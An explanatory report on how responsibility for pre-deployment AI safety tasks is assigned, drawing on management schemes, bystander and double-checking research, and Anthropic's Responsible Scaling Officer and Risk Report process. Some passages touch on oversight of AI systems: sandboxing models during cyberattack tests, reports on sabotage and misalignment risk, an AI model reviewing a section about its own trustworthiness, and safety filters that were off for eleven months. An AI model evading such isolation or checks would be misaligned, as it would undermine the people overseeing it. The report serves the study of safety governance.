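# Who is accountable for safety work before an AI model is deployed, in companies and in governments

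## What a pre-deployment safety task is and what it means to be accountable for one

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, do safety work on each new model before they release it. Their staff test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, try to get around its safeguards, protect it against theft, and record their findings. A pre-deployment safety task is any one piece of this work that the developer should finish before releasing the model or before its own employees start using it. Use inside the company is called internal deployment, and it often begins before the public release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI sets out different precautions for each stage: sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal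 deployment, and protection against misuse at scale after release.

Developers can foresee many of these tasks. In February 2026 Anthropic publicly set itself the goal that by January 1, 2027 it would find jailbreaks (ways past a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on October 6, 2026. Anthropic had called it a research problem and had only moderate confidence of success, but the task had a description and a date, so anyone could ask on that date whether the company had done it. When a developer leaves a foreseen task like this undone, the fault lies in how it organised the work.

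The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, pointed out in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that testers cannot identify every risk before deployment. It argued that companies that put a model to use should share accountability with the company that built it.

### One imagined release

Take an invented developer that plans to release a model on September 1. In April it lists seven pieces of work.

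The evaluation team runs dangerous-capability tests, which measure how much the model could help with harmful tasks such as a cyberattack. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), OpenAI compares its models' scores with levels it set in advance and treats a single round of results as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because better tools or techniques may draw more out of the same model. A red team (staff who play the attacker) then tests the safeguards. Security engineers encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and restrict who can reach them. Infrastructure engineers isolate the test environment so that a model instructed to attack a practice network cannot reach a real one.

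Specialists then combine the results in a risk report on how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. Someone approves, delays or refuses the release. Finally, legal staff send the authorities whatever the law requires. For example, CIO Dive (May 2026) reported that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for technical documentation that EU officials can review.

The table shows one way to hand out this work. The "safety officer" is an executive with the power to block the release.

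| Task | Who does it | Who answers for it | Who can stop the release over it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Evaluation team | Head of evaluations | Safety officer or chief executive | Outside evaluators |
| Tests of safeguards | Red team | Head of safeguards | Safety officer or chief executive | Outside red team |
| Security work | Security engineers | Chief information security officer | Safety officer or chief executive | Outside auditors |
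| Isolation of the test environment | Infrastructure engineers | Head of evaluations | Safety officer; head of evaluations can halt the tests | Security staff with a separate chain of command |
| Risk report | Subject specialists | Safety officer | Safety officer or chief executive | Outside reviewers |
| Approval | Chief executive and safety officer | Chief executive | Board | Internal audit |
| Notice to authorities | Legal staff | General counsel | General counsel or chief executive | The authority |

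The head of evaluations is accountable for the capability tests but cannot stop the release. If the tests run late, this person can only try to persuade the safety officer to wait. That may work well, but only if the safety officer hears about the delay and cares about it. Isolating the test environment can fail for a different reason. Infrastructure engineers build the environment and evaluators use it, so each group can easily assume that the other has closed the network connection.

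Developers assign these responsibilities differently. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's specialists draft the risk report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and what follows for deployment. They then send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months instead of with every model, and adds an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one. The section of OpenAI's framework on responsibility for risk management names two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC for California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU code, and assigns oversight to the Irish company's board. A court or regulator can use this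 to identify the relevant company, but the section leaves it to other documents to specify who reviews the test results on a given day.

### Responsible, accountable, and three lines of defence

Project managers have a standard scheme for such tables, called RACI after its four roles. The responsible person does the work. The accountable person answers for whether it got done. Consulted people give their views before the decision, and informed people only hear the outcome. For the imagined risk report, the specialists are responsible, the safety officer is accountable, the heads of evaluations and safeguards are consulted, and the board is informed.

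Basic RACI has no letter for the power to stop something or for an independent check, and both matter a lot in pre-deployment safety work. Anthropic normally just informs its board and the Trust of an approved risk report. But both bodies must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. A chart that marked the board "informed" would miss this change in the board's decision rights (its authority to approve, delay, stop or waive something).

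Some technology companies combine the responsible and accountable roles in one "directly responsible individual", or DRI. *Directly Responsible Individuals (DRI)*, a page in the staff handbook of the software company GitLab, credits the term to Apple. The DRI gets the project done or finds the people who can, and has the final say. GitLab makes exceptions for work that involves three or more functions or could present significant risk to the business, where someone else may make the final decision. A frontier model release would meet both conditions, so even under GitLab's rules the person who runs it might well not be the person who approves it.

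A "risk owner" is responsible for a risk rather than a task. The owner of the biological-weapons risk, for instance, would be concerned with the capability tests, the safeguards and the security of the model's weights. The distinction matters because a team can finish every task on its list and still find that the remaining risk is too high.

Banks and other large firms often arrange these roles in three lines of defence. Operating managers, who make the product, also manage its risks. A separate risk function advises them and challenges their decisions. Internal audit is independent of management, examines the work of both groups and reports to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies this model to an AI developer. Research leads or product managers would be responsible for risks day to day, under a chief technology officer or chief scientific officer.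 A chief risk officer would be the single point of accountability for the risk management process. Smaller laboratories would probably have to create an internal audit team from scratch, since they did not usually have one when the paper was written.

Schuett advised against splitting the top responsibility between executives because that can dilute it, and thought a new AI-only risk team at a big technology company could have the same effect. Critics say the three lines model may itself spread responsibility among so many people that nobody is in charge. They add that risk staff may see only what operating managers choose to show them. Schuett thought the model worth adopting anyway, but he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence he did find concerns only internal audit. For example, in a survey of 37 heads of audit in Germany, managers of audited units perceived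 a greater fall in risk than other managers did. The three lines model is popular (75% of internal auditors in a 2015 survey said their organisation used it), but that is little evidence that it reduces risk.

### Accountable to whom?

All of these schemes use "accountable" loosely. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gives the word a narrower meaning that scholars of public administration can test against real arrangements. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a boss. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

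By this standard, a developer that publishes a risk report is transparent, which is useful, but not yet accountable. A particular forum must be able to question the report, and the developer must face possible consequences. Bovens counts bad publicity and a forum's veto as consequences, as well as fines. He also allows for forums such as ombudsmen, who expose a failure and leave others to act on it. He treats accountability as coming after the fact, though people who expect questions later may well behave better beforehand.

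At GitLab, by contrast, DRIs "do not owe anyone an explanation for their decisions", because the company thinks people who must explain too much will start to hide their projects. They do still face consequences, and its handbook gives the example of the Apple executive who lost his job after the release of Apple's faulty Maps app. This arrangement seems fair for a product feature but is harder to defend for a safety task, because the explanation is often the only way for a checker to learn that a test covered an old version of the model.

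Even a forum with every power may struggle to identify the right actor. Suppose the imagined model is released with an untested filter. The red team tested the July version, an engineer changed the filter in August, the report's author copied the July result, and the chief executive relied on that report to approve the release. Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. He rejected the usual answers of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everybody, and preferred to look at what each person caused and chose.

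Bovens compares four strategies that a forum can use:

- It can hold the organisation itself to account, which spares it the search for individuals.
- It can start with the highest official and let superiors question their own staff.
- It can pick any member to answer for the whole, which is quick but hard to square with ordinary ideas of guilt.
- It can judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens finds this the most adequate morally, though outsiders often cannot tell who did what.

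Braham and van Hees, who write on the philosophy of responsibility, distinguish two problems within Thompson's. A responsibility void is an outcome for which no individual is responsible. Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. In the filter example, if everyone acted reasonably on what they knew, the outcome is a responsibility void. If the engineer should have announced the change and the red team should have asked about changes, responsibility is fragmented.

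Naming an owner in April partly solves this problem. The owner has agreed to make sure the filter is tested before release, so there is someone to ask in September, whoever did the work. But blaming the owner would still be unfair if they could not have known about the August change. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, added that the problem of many hands makes failures harder to investigate and correct.

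### Why small chances of a miss add up

The following numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose a release involves twelve tasks, which is easy to reach once the developer tests separately for each kind of danger. Suppose also that it finishes each task on time with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that it finishes all twelve is

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54.

So in nearly half of the developer's releases, at least one task is unfinished on release day, although each task looks well managed on its own. To finish all twelve in 95% of releases, the developer would need about a 0.996 probability of finishing each task on time.

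If one of the twelve tasks has no owner and its chance of completion falls to a half, the chance of completing the whole set drops to 0.95¹¹ × 0.5, or about 28%. If all twelve tasks keep their owners and a checker catches four out of five unfinished tasks early enough for the owner to finish them, each task's chance of completion is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99. The developer then completes the full set in about 89% of releases.

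The weakest assumption here is that tasks are missed independently. If management brings the release date forward, many tasks will run late together. If each task has a 95% chance of being finished, the chance of finishing all twelve could be anywhere from 40%, if misses never coincide, to 95%, if they always do. In the second case, most releases have every task finished, but the rest have all twelve missing. The calculation also depends on the assumption that a task is more likely to be finished if it has an owner, which is a question for the experiments on shared responsibility.

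### Four ways an assignment fails

Schuett describes two ways a task can end up with no owner. Either nobody ever took responsibility for the risk, or two teams each believe the other has it. The second is harder to spot because both teams will sincerely say that someone is dealing with it. Psychologists call a related tendency diffusion of responsibility, in which each person does less when others could also act.

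A task may also have a named owner who lacks the authority to get staff, see the results or delay the release. Schuett lists missing expertise, information and time among the reasons a responsible person may fail to manage a risk. Afterwards, people can easily mistake this failure for personal negligence. One check is to ask in April what the owner could do in August if the work were running late.

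An owner with plenty of authority may also waive the task, which means going ahead without it or before it is complete. This can be the right decision, for example when a later test has made an earlier one pointless. Accountability depends on whether anyone independent can question the waiver and the reasons for it, and on whether the owner records both, because without a record others can't tell a waived task from a forgotten one.

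Finally, the developer can redefine the task or drop it, and then nobody counts as late. Anthropic recognizes this danger and promises to try to avoid weakening its safety goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them". But the same policy replaced an earlier commitment to bring the risk from its own models down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now keeps its own plans separate from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list by the critic Nathan Calvin, who describes the change as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Readers can debate the change because the company publishes a dated list of the policy's versions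 and says what it changed. If a developer quietly edited its list of tasks instead, an outsider would see only that it had completed everything on it.

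## Does one owner work better than several? The arguments and the experiments

The calculation with twelve tasks assumed that people finish a task more often when it has an owner. Many managers treat this as common sense, but some consultants disagree. No developer seems to have tested it by giving half of its safety tasks an owner and leaving the rest to the group, so the evidence comes from laboratory studies of students, studies of nurses, and a few simple models.

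### The case for and the case against

The case for one owner starts with the risk that a shared task won't get done. If any of five team leads could check that the test environment is isolated, each may assume that another has done so. Once the developer makes one of them responsible for the check, that person can no longer assume this, and everyone else knows whom to ask.

In ColoradoBiz's *It’s not just tragedy or danger that diffuses responsibility*, an executive describes being accountable for a retail chain's growth in 19 US states until a new chief executive required five people to sign off on every new site. By this account, nobody was then solely responsible, nobody cared as much, and the company opened many shops in poor locations. This is weak evidence because it is one person's memory of a reorganisation that took away their authority, but the mechanism is plausible.

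The essay *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* calls for directly responsible individuals for AI safety in the companies that build AI and in every organisation that uses it. It cites a rule from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that you can delegate the work of managing a risk but not the accountability for it. This partly answers the worry that one owner will have too much to do, since the owner can delegate as much of the work as they like.

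On the other side, Minard and Mellendorf (2026), both of the consultancy Crowe, argue in *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner* that the search for a single owner is itself the problem. In their example, customer service deploys a chatbot, data scientists train it, engineers monitor it and the compliance department governs it. No group knows enough to own the whole system, and when the chatbot fails, the cause is usually a handoff that everyone assumed someone else owned. They also warn of "passive ownership", where someone is listed as the owner on a chart but nothing happens as a result.

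There are other objections to having a single owner. If the owner falls ill or resigns, the task stops. An owner with too many tasks at once may do all of them badly. Colleagues who would have spoken up may decide that the problem is now someone else's business. The owner is also a convenient scapegoat, which matters more when regulators can hold the owner personally liable, as they did with a manager at the British bank TSB.

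Minard and Mellendorf are less opposed to owners than their title suggests. They want a chart that assigns an accountable party to each category of AI risk, and they want companies to specify in advance who can pause a deployment and under what conditions. One participant in their webinar complained that the company had an AI committee but nobody wanted to sign off on risk, which sounds like a problem of too few owners.

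Much of the disagreement is about how much one person can own. One engineer can probably own the isolation of a test environment, but nobody can know enough to own "AI risk" at a bank with hundreds of uses for AI. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out a whole safety framework, a job whose scope is somewhere in between.

### Students, smoke and street fights

The best-known evidence for diffusion of responsibility comes from *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968). They put each student alone in a small room to discuss college life over an intercom with what seemed to be other students but were recordings. One of the recorded voices then seemed to have an epileptic seizure. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out whether anyone else had gone for help.

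The last column of the table uses Darley and Latané's formula for the chance that at least one of n listeners helps, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is each listener's chance of helping.

| Listeners, as the student believed | Students tested | Reported the seizure before the voice cut off | Average time to report | Chance that at least one listener would report it by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
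| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

Each person did much less when others could also act. The victim's chance of getting help before the voice cut off barely changed, because more people could provide it, but the help came later. Forty-five seconds into the seizure, a lone listener would have helped in about half of cases, and a group of five in none. This delay may be the most important result for a task with a release date. No student who had failed to act within three minutes ever reported the seizure.

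Many of the students who did nothing had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Students who believed that others were listening said this had not affected their behaviour, but the results show that it had. If a manager asks staff whether shared responsibility slows them down, they may therefore sincerely give the wrong answer.

Groups can also do worse than one person. The essay *Bystander Apathy* describes a later experiment by the same two psychologists, in which smoke entered a room where students were waiting. Of the students who waited alone, 75% reported it. When three waited together, at least one reported it in only 38% of cases. If the three had acted independently, each as likely to report it as a student alone, the figure would have been 98%. But they could see each other, and each apparently took the others' calm as a sign that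 nothing was wrong, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. The same could easily happen in a review meeting where several people doubt a test result and nobody wants to be the first to say so.

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. The effect was weaker when the situation was dangerous, when a perpetrator was present, when helpers risked physical harm, and when the bystanders knew each other.

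In an earlier experiment by Fischer, which The Psychologist reported, participants had the chance to help a woman when a man turned violent. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, against 6% of those sitting with another person. When he was large and brutish, 44% of those alone and 40% of those with another person did. Fischer and Greitemeyer (2013) report in *The Positive Bystander Effect* that passive bystanders can even increase helping when the helper expects serious negative consequences.

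Bystanders seem even more likely to help in real emergencies. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. On average, 16 bystanders were present, and at least one intervened in 90.9% of cases. Each additional bystander was associated with 10% higher odds that someone would intervene.

The bystander experiments may apply only partly to engineers with a task list. The bystander effect is strongest when nothing looks dangerous, and an unfinished safety test doesn't look dangerous. Teams in a large company often can't see each other's work, much like the students on the intercom. But engineers know their colleagues, can message them, and have months to act. Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) argue that bystander apathy is a reflexive emotional reaction, in which distress makes people freeze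 or avoid the situation. If they are right, the experiments are weaker evidence about work that people plan calmly.

None of these experiments involved a named owner, either. The closest everyday equivalent is probably the common advice, repeated in an article from Dartmouth, that a victim should call out to one specific person in the crowd. That advice is sensible, but these experiments did not test it.

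### The volunteer's dilemma

In 1985, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann used a game he called the volunteer's dilemma to show that diffusion of responsibility can arise even among perfectly rational people.

Suppose n people would each gain b if a job gets done. Any of them can volunteer to do it, but whoever volunteers loses c, which is less than b. One volunteer is enough, and if nobody volunteers, everyone gets nothing. They all choose at the same time without talking.

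A person who volunteers gets b − c for certain, while one who holds back gets b only if at least one of the others volunteers. Let q be the probability that any one person holds back. The probability that all n − 1 others hold back is then qⁿ⁻¹, so holding back is worth b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹) on average.

If everyone uses the same strategy and sometimes does each, the two options must be worth the same. Otherwise everyone would switch to the better one. So

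b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

Nobody acts when all n people hold back, which happens with probability

qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, a person acting alone always does the job. With two people, each volunteers 80% of the time and the job goes undone 4% of the time. With five people, each volunteers only 33% of the time and it goes undone 13% of the time. With ten, the figures are 16% and 17%. As the group grows, the chance that no one does the job approaches 20%, the ratio of cost to benefit.

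Larger groups do worse in Diekmann's game, unlike the crowds in Philpot's footage. This is probably because people in a street can watch each other and join in, while Diekmann's players choose without seeing what the others do.

The same game has other stable outcomes, in which one particular person always acts and the rest never do. There is one such outcome for each person, and the players have no way to agree on which to choose. Naming an owner solves this without changing what anyone stands to gain or lose. The owner acts because they expect no help, and the others hold back because they expect the owner to act.

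The model also makes some objections to owners more precise. Suppose the owner's cost of doing the job, c, is greater than their benefit, b. This is quite possible with safety work, because the whole company shares the benefit while the owner has to argue with colleagues about delaying the release. The owner then does nothing, and if the others still trust the owner, the job never gets done. Five people with no owner would have done it 87% of the time. Management can reduce c by giving the owner staff and the authority to delay the release. It can also add a penalty d for failure, so that the owner acts whenever c is less than b + d, but a penalty only works if someone would notice the failure.

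Suppose instead that the owner intends to do the job but fails with probability m, through illness or overload. One owner then does better than five unassigned people if m is below 13%. If m is above 20%, it is worthwhile for a colleague to step in, but the colleagues must again guess which of them will. Naming a deputy avoids this guessing. It also addresses much of the concern about a single point of failure, provided the deputy knows exactly when to take over.

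### Answering for the process or for the result

Once there is an owner, someone has to decide what to judge them on. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the psychological experiments on how people think when they expect to have to justify themselves. People can be held accountable for outcomes, meaning the result of a decision, or for process, meaning how they reached it.

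Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People are most likely to think carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in the process than in a particular outcome. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to shift their views towards it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to put their effort into defending what they did.

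An owner of capability tests often lacks the conditions that worked well in the experiments. For example, they know that the chief executive hopes to release the model on September 1, and they may not have to explain themselves until the tests are over. Telling the owner in April that an outside specialist will review the methods in August would come much closer to those conditions.

Another reason to judge safety work by its process is that good results over a few releases are weak evidence that the owner did the work. A developer can skip a biological-weapons test and suffer no harm, because most models would have passed or nobody tried to misuse this one. But most of the experiments that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed involved people making short judgements in a laboratory, often students with no career at stake. People judged by process may also follow the required steps without doing the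 work carefully.

### Two nurses and one syringe

Hospitals provide evidence about professionals doing assigned work. Many require a second nurse to check certain medicines before the first nurse gives them to a patient. The check is independent if the second nurse works out the drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. Researchers call it primed if the first nurse shares information that could influence the second.

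In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Compliance was high, with nurses carrying out some form of complete check for more than 93% of them, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent.

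Where the rules required a double-check, the researchers found no significant link between checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. Where the rules left it to the nurses, they chose to double-check 26% of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. The nurses who chose to check may have been more careful or had a quieter shift, so these results don't show that voluntary checks work and compulsory ones don't. The study also included so few independent checks that it provides almost no evidence of how well they work.

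Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses, which nurses could have spent on something else.

Other studies are inconclusive. Koyama and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one. The researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

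The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied to Koyama's review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*. It agreed that high-quality studies are lacking but argued that hospitals should still use independent checks selectively. That seems reasonable, since hospitals rarely carry out the checks properly and the lack of evidence doesn't show that the checks fail.

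Simulations show some of the ways double-checks fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, staff made 29 errors that the double-check could have caught, and all of them reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses went over the incorrect step together and didn't notice it was wrong. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff typically completed one of the seven items in the double-check.

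Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed why nurses do not always double-check. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a free second nurse and the belief that the check was unnecessary. They note that a double-check may shift responsibility between the two checkers and make each less attentive, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. They recommend that hospitals define what an independent check is, require it mainly in higher-risk situations, and provide the staff to do it.

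A nurse repeats the same check many times, whereas a specialist may spend several weeks reviewing a model's risk report and do so only a few times a year. Boredom should therefore be less of a problem for AI developers, but priming could be just as bad. A reviewer who receives the evaluation team's conclusions along with its data is much like a nurse who hears "five milligrams, right?" An AI developer that records only whether a review took place would also miss the problem, just as a compliance figure would not have revealed it on the children's wards.

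### When more people make a system less safe

Engineers often improve reliability by adding spare parts, which they call redundancy. If one owner misses 10% of faults and a second checker also misses 10%, independently of the first, then 1% of faults get past both (0.1 × 0.1).

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that this reasoning can fail with people. He was writing about proposals to put more guards at US nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and he described three ways extra guards could make a site less secure. An extra guard might be working for the attackers, an example of a common-mode error, in which a single fault disables the whole system. Guards might shirk because they rely on each other, and managers who feel safer might take more risks.

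Now suppose both checkers shirk because each knows about the other. If each misses a share m of faults, together they miss m², which exceeds the single owner's 10% once m is above √0.1, or about 32%. If each misses 35%, more than 12% of faults get past both, so the developer pays for a second checker and catches fewer faults than with one.

Shared blind spots weaken redundancy even if neither checker becomes less careful. Suppose each checker still misses 10% of faults, but half of those are faults that neither could see, perhaps because both use the same testing software. Adding the second checker then cuts the share of missed faults from 10% to about 5.3%, rather than to the 1% expected if all their misses were independent.

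The designer Don Norman agrees with Sagan. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that they missed the fault partly because there were so many of them. They may instead have shared a blind spot, and one crash is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Norman also warns that if safety rules obstruct the work, the most dedicated staff will find ways around them.

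Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that whether adding guards helps depends on how much each one relaxes as a result, and that no public data on this existed. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn thought it more plausible that each extra guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by a fixed proportion. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

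| Guards | Each extra guard takes off 15 points | Each extra guard takes off 15% | Each extra guard takes off 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even on Sagan's assumption, two guards are better than one. The collapse comes only when more guards are added, and it depends on a rule under which six guards together do nothing. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms and found support for two, common-mode errors and shirking. Because the simulation took its rules from Sagan's argument, it can show that the argument is consistent but not how much real guards shirk.

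Bunn also saw advantages in having more guards. Guards who expect to be overwhelmed may run away, so reinforcements can make each of them more effective. A larger force can also follow a two-man rule, under which nobody is alone where a single traitor could cause a catastrophe.

Another reply to Sagan matters more for AI developers. His guards all do the same job, whereas an owner and an independent checker do different ones. The owner has to get the safeguards tested before release. The checker has to find out whether the owner did so, but isn't responsible for completing the tests. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* describes how US bank regulators drew this distinction in 2011, when they applied the three lines of defence to financial models. The regulators want "effective challenge", meaning that informed and objective people push back on the model.

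Under this separation, an owner may still become less careful, but would have to become much less careful to cancel the benefit of the check. In the twelve-task calculation, the checker cut the share of unfinished tasks from 5% to 1%. With that checker, the owner would have to leave 25% unfinished before the developer was back to 5%. The bigger danger is a checker who reads only the owner's summary and so catches almost nothing.

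A developer can measure whether adding reviewers helps. Nuclear sites stage mock attacks to test their guards, and Bunn suggested using the results to find out how performance changes with the size of the force. Similarly, an AI developer could plant a known fault in a test report, such as a result from an older version of the model, and count how many reviewers find it. Bunn warned that guards know when an exercise is under way, which hides any shirking, so the developer should not announce which report contains the fault.

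## Anthropic: one responsible officer and a public list of safety goals

Since 2023, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has made one person responsible for its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, lists the officer's appointment among the procedural commitments in the framework's first version.

### Six duties for one officer

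Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 8, 2026, Anthropic gives the RSO six duties:

- propose changes to the policy when it needs them
- approve decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
- check that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, fit the policy
- oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources
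- receive and deal with reports that someone may have broken the policy
- decide how to interpret and apply the policy.

The RSO therefore has much more authority than the head of evaluations in the imagined release. But the RSO also interprets the rules, helps rewrite them and hears complaints about breaches. An RSO about to miss a requirement could decide that it did not apply, or propose to change it.

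The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic publishes the new version, with a list of differences, by the day it takes effect. The policy requires none of these steps when the RSO only interprets a rule.

### Who has held the post

The news site AI Productivity reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took over as RSO in 2024 from Sam McCandlish, who was chief technology officer. The policy doesn't name the RSO. Kaplan apparently still had the job in April 2026, when Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details* listed the chief science officer among the people who could veto a big advance in capabilities.

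In Schuett's three lines of defence, chief technology and science officers belong in the first line, with the teams that build the product. Anthropic has twice given the job of approving models to an executive from the first line. A chief science officer understands the models, and colleagues will probably listen to him. But he also has a professional interest in the next model's success and may be reviewing work he directed, so somebody else has to provide the independent check.

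McCandlish is still involved in safety. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote in November 2026 that he leads much of Anthropic's safety work, and he promised a report on how well the company is meeting its policy. He did not explain how he and the RSO divide that work.

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. The RSO receives these reports, so staff can also choose at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. *Anthropic Appoints Chris Liddell To Board Of Directors* (Chowdhry, 2026) lists the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a director. Since Amodei and the RSO approve Risk Reports together, a complaint about an approval should go to a different director, but the policy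 does not require this.

The board receives a quarterly update on all reported breaches, including those Anthropic could not substantiate. If a breach is real and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly. In early 2026 Anthropic also gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which could help people who have doubts but do not want to accuse anyone.

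### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

Anthropic sets a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. The report covers every model that is public on that date. It also covers models used only inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier reports described. (A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend.) The August 2026 report, for example, included an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release.

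Anthropic's specialists then write the draft. They describe how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what the tests found and which safeguards are in place. They must also report any safeguards that have changed since the last report and any safety goals the company missed.

Anthropic tried out the next step, internal criticism, in 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) named four drafters and two internal reviewers in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and published the internal review together with one by METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw a draft of the internal criticism and got answers to more than two dozen questions when it reviewed part of the February 2026 Risk Report. An outsider who sees the internal criticism depends less on the drafters' summary.

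For the August report, Anthropic also asked its model Claude Mythos 5 to review the section on misalignment. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, the model had access to many internal messages and the company's source code, and finished in 24 minutes. It judged the section honest but found one passage more reassuring than the evidence justified. This may be a useful extra check, but it isn't independent, because the section was about whether models like Mythos 5 can be trusted.

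The chief executive and the RSO make their decision before they send the report to the board and the Trust. If Anthropic has arranged a formal outside review, the reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so they will often be commenting on a decision already made. Anthropic hopes to complete outside reviews before the board and the Trust look at the report, and may later require this.

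The board and the Trust must approve the report when the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. The report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected the conclusion, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and press for regulation. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the comparison matters enough to require this approval. In practice the chief executive and the RSO probably do, since they see the report first. The board and the Trust could still object, but only after the decision had been made.

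The Trust has some influence over ordinary reports too. Since April 2026 it has been able to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers and demand an outside review of any Risk Report. The company must also brief it regularly on tests, safeguards and plans. These powers help the Trust learn about problems, but they don't let it block an ordinary report. It can also comment in public, and it wrote the closing commentary in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026).

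### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic uses classifiers, which are automatic filters, to block conversations that could help someone make a biological weapon. In a serious failure disclosed in the August report, these filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors rated Claude's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms.

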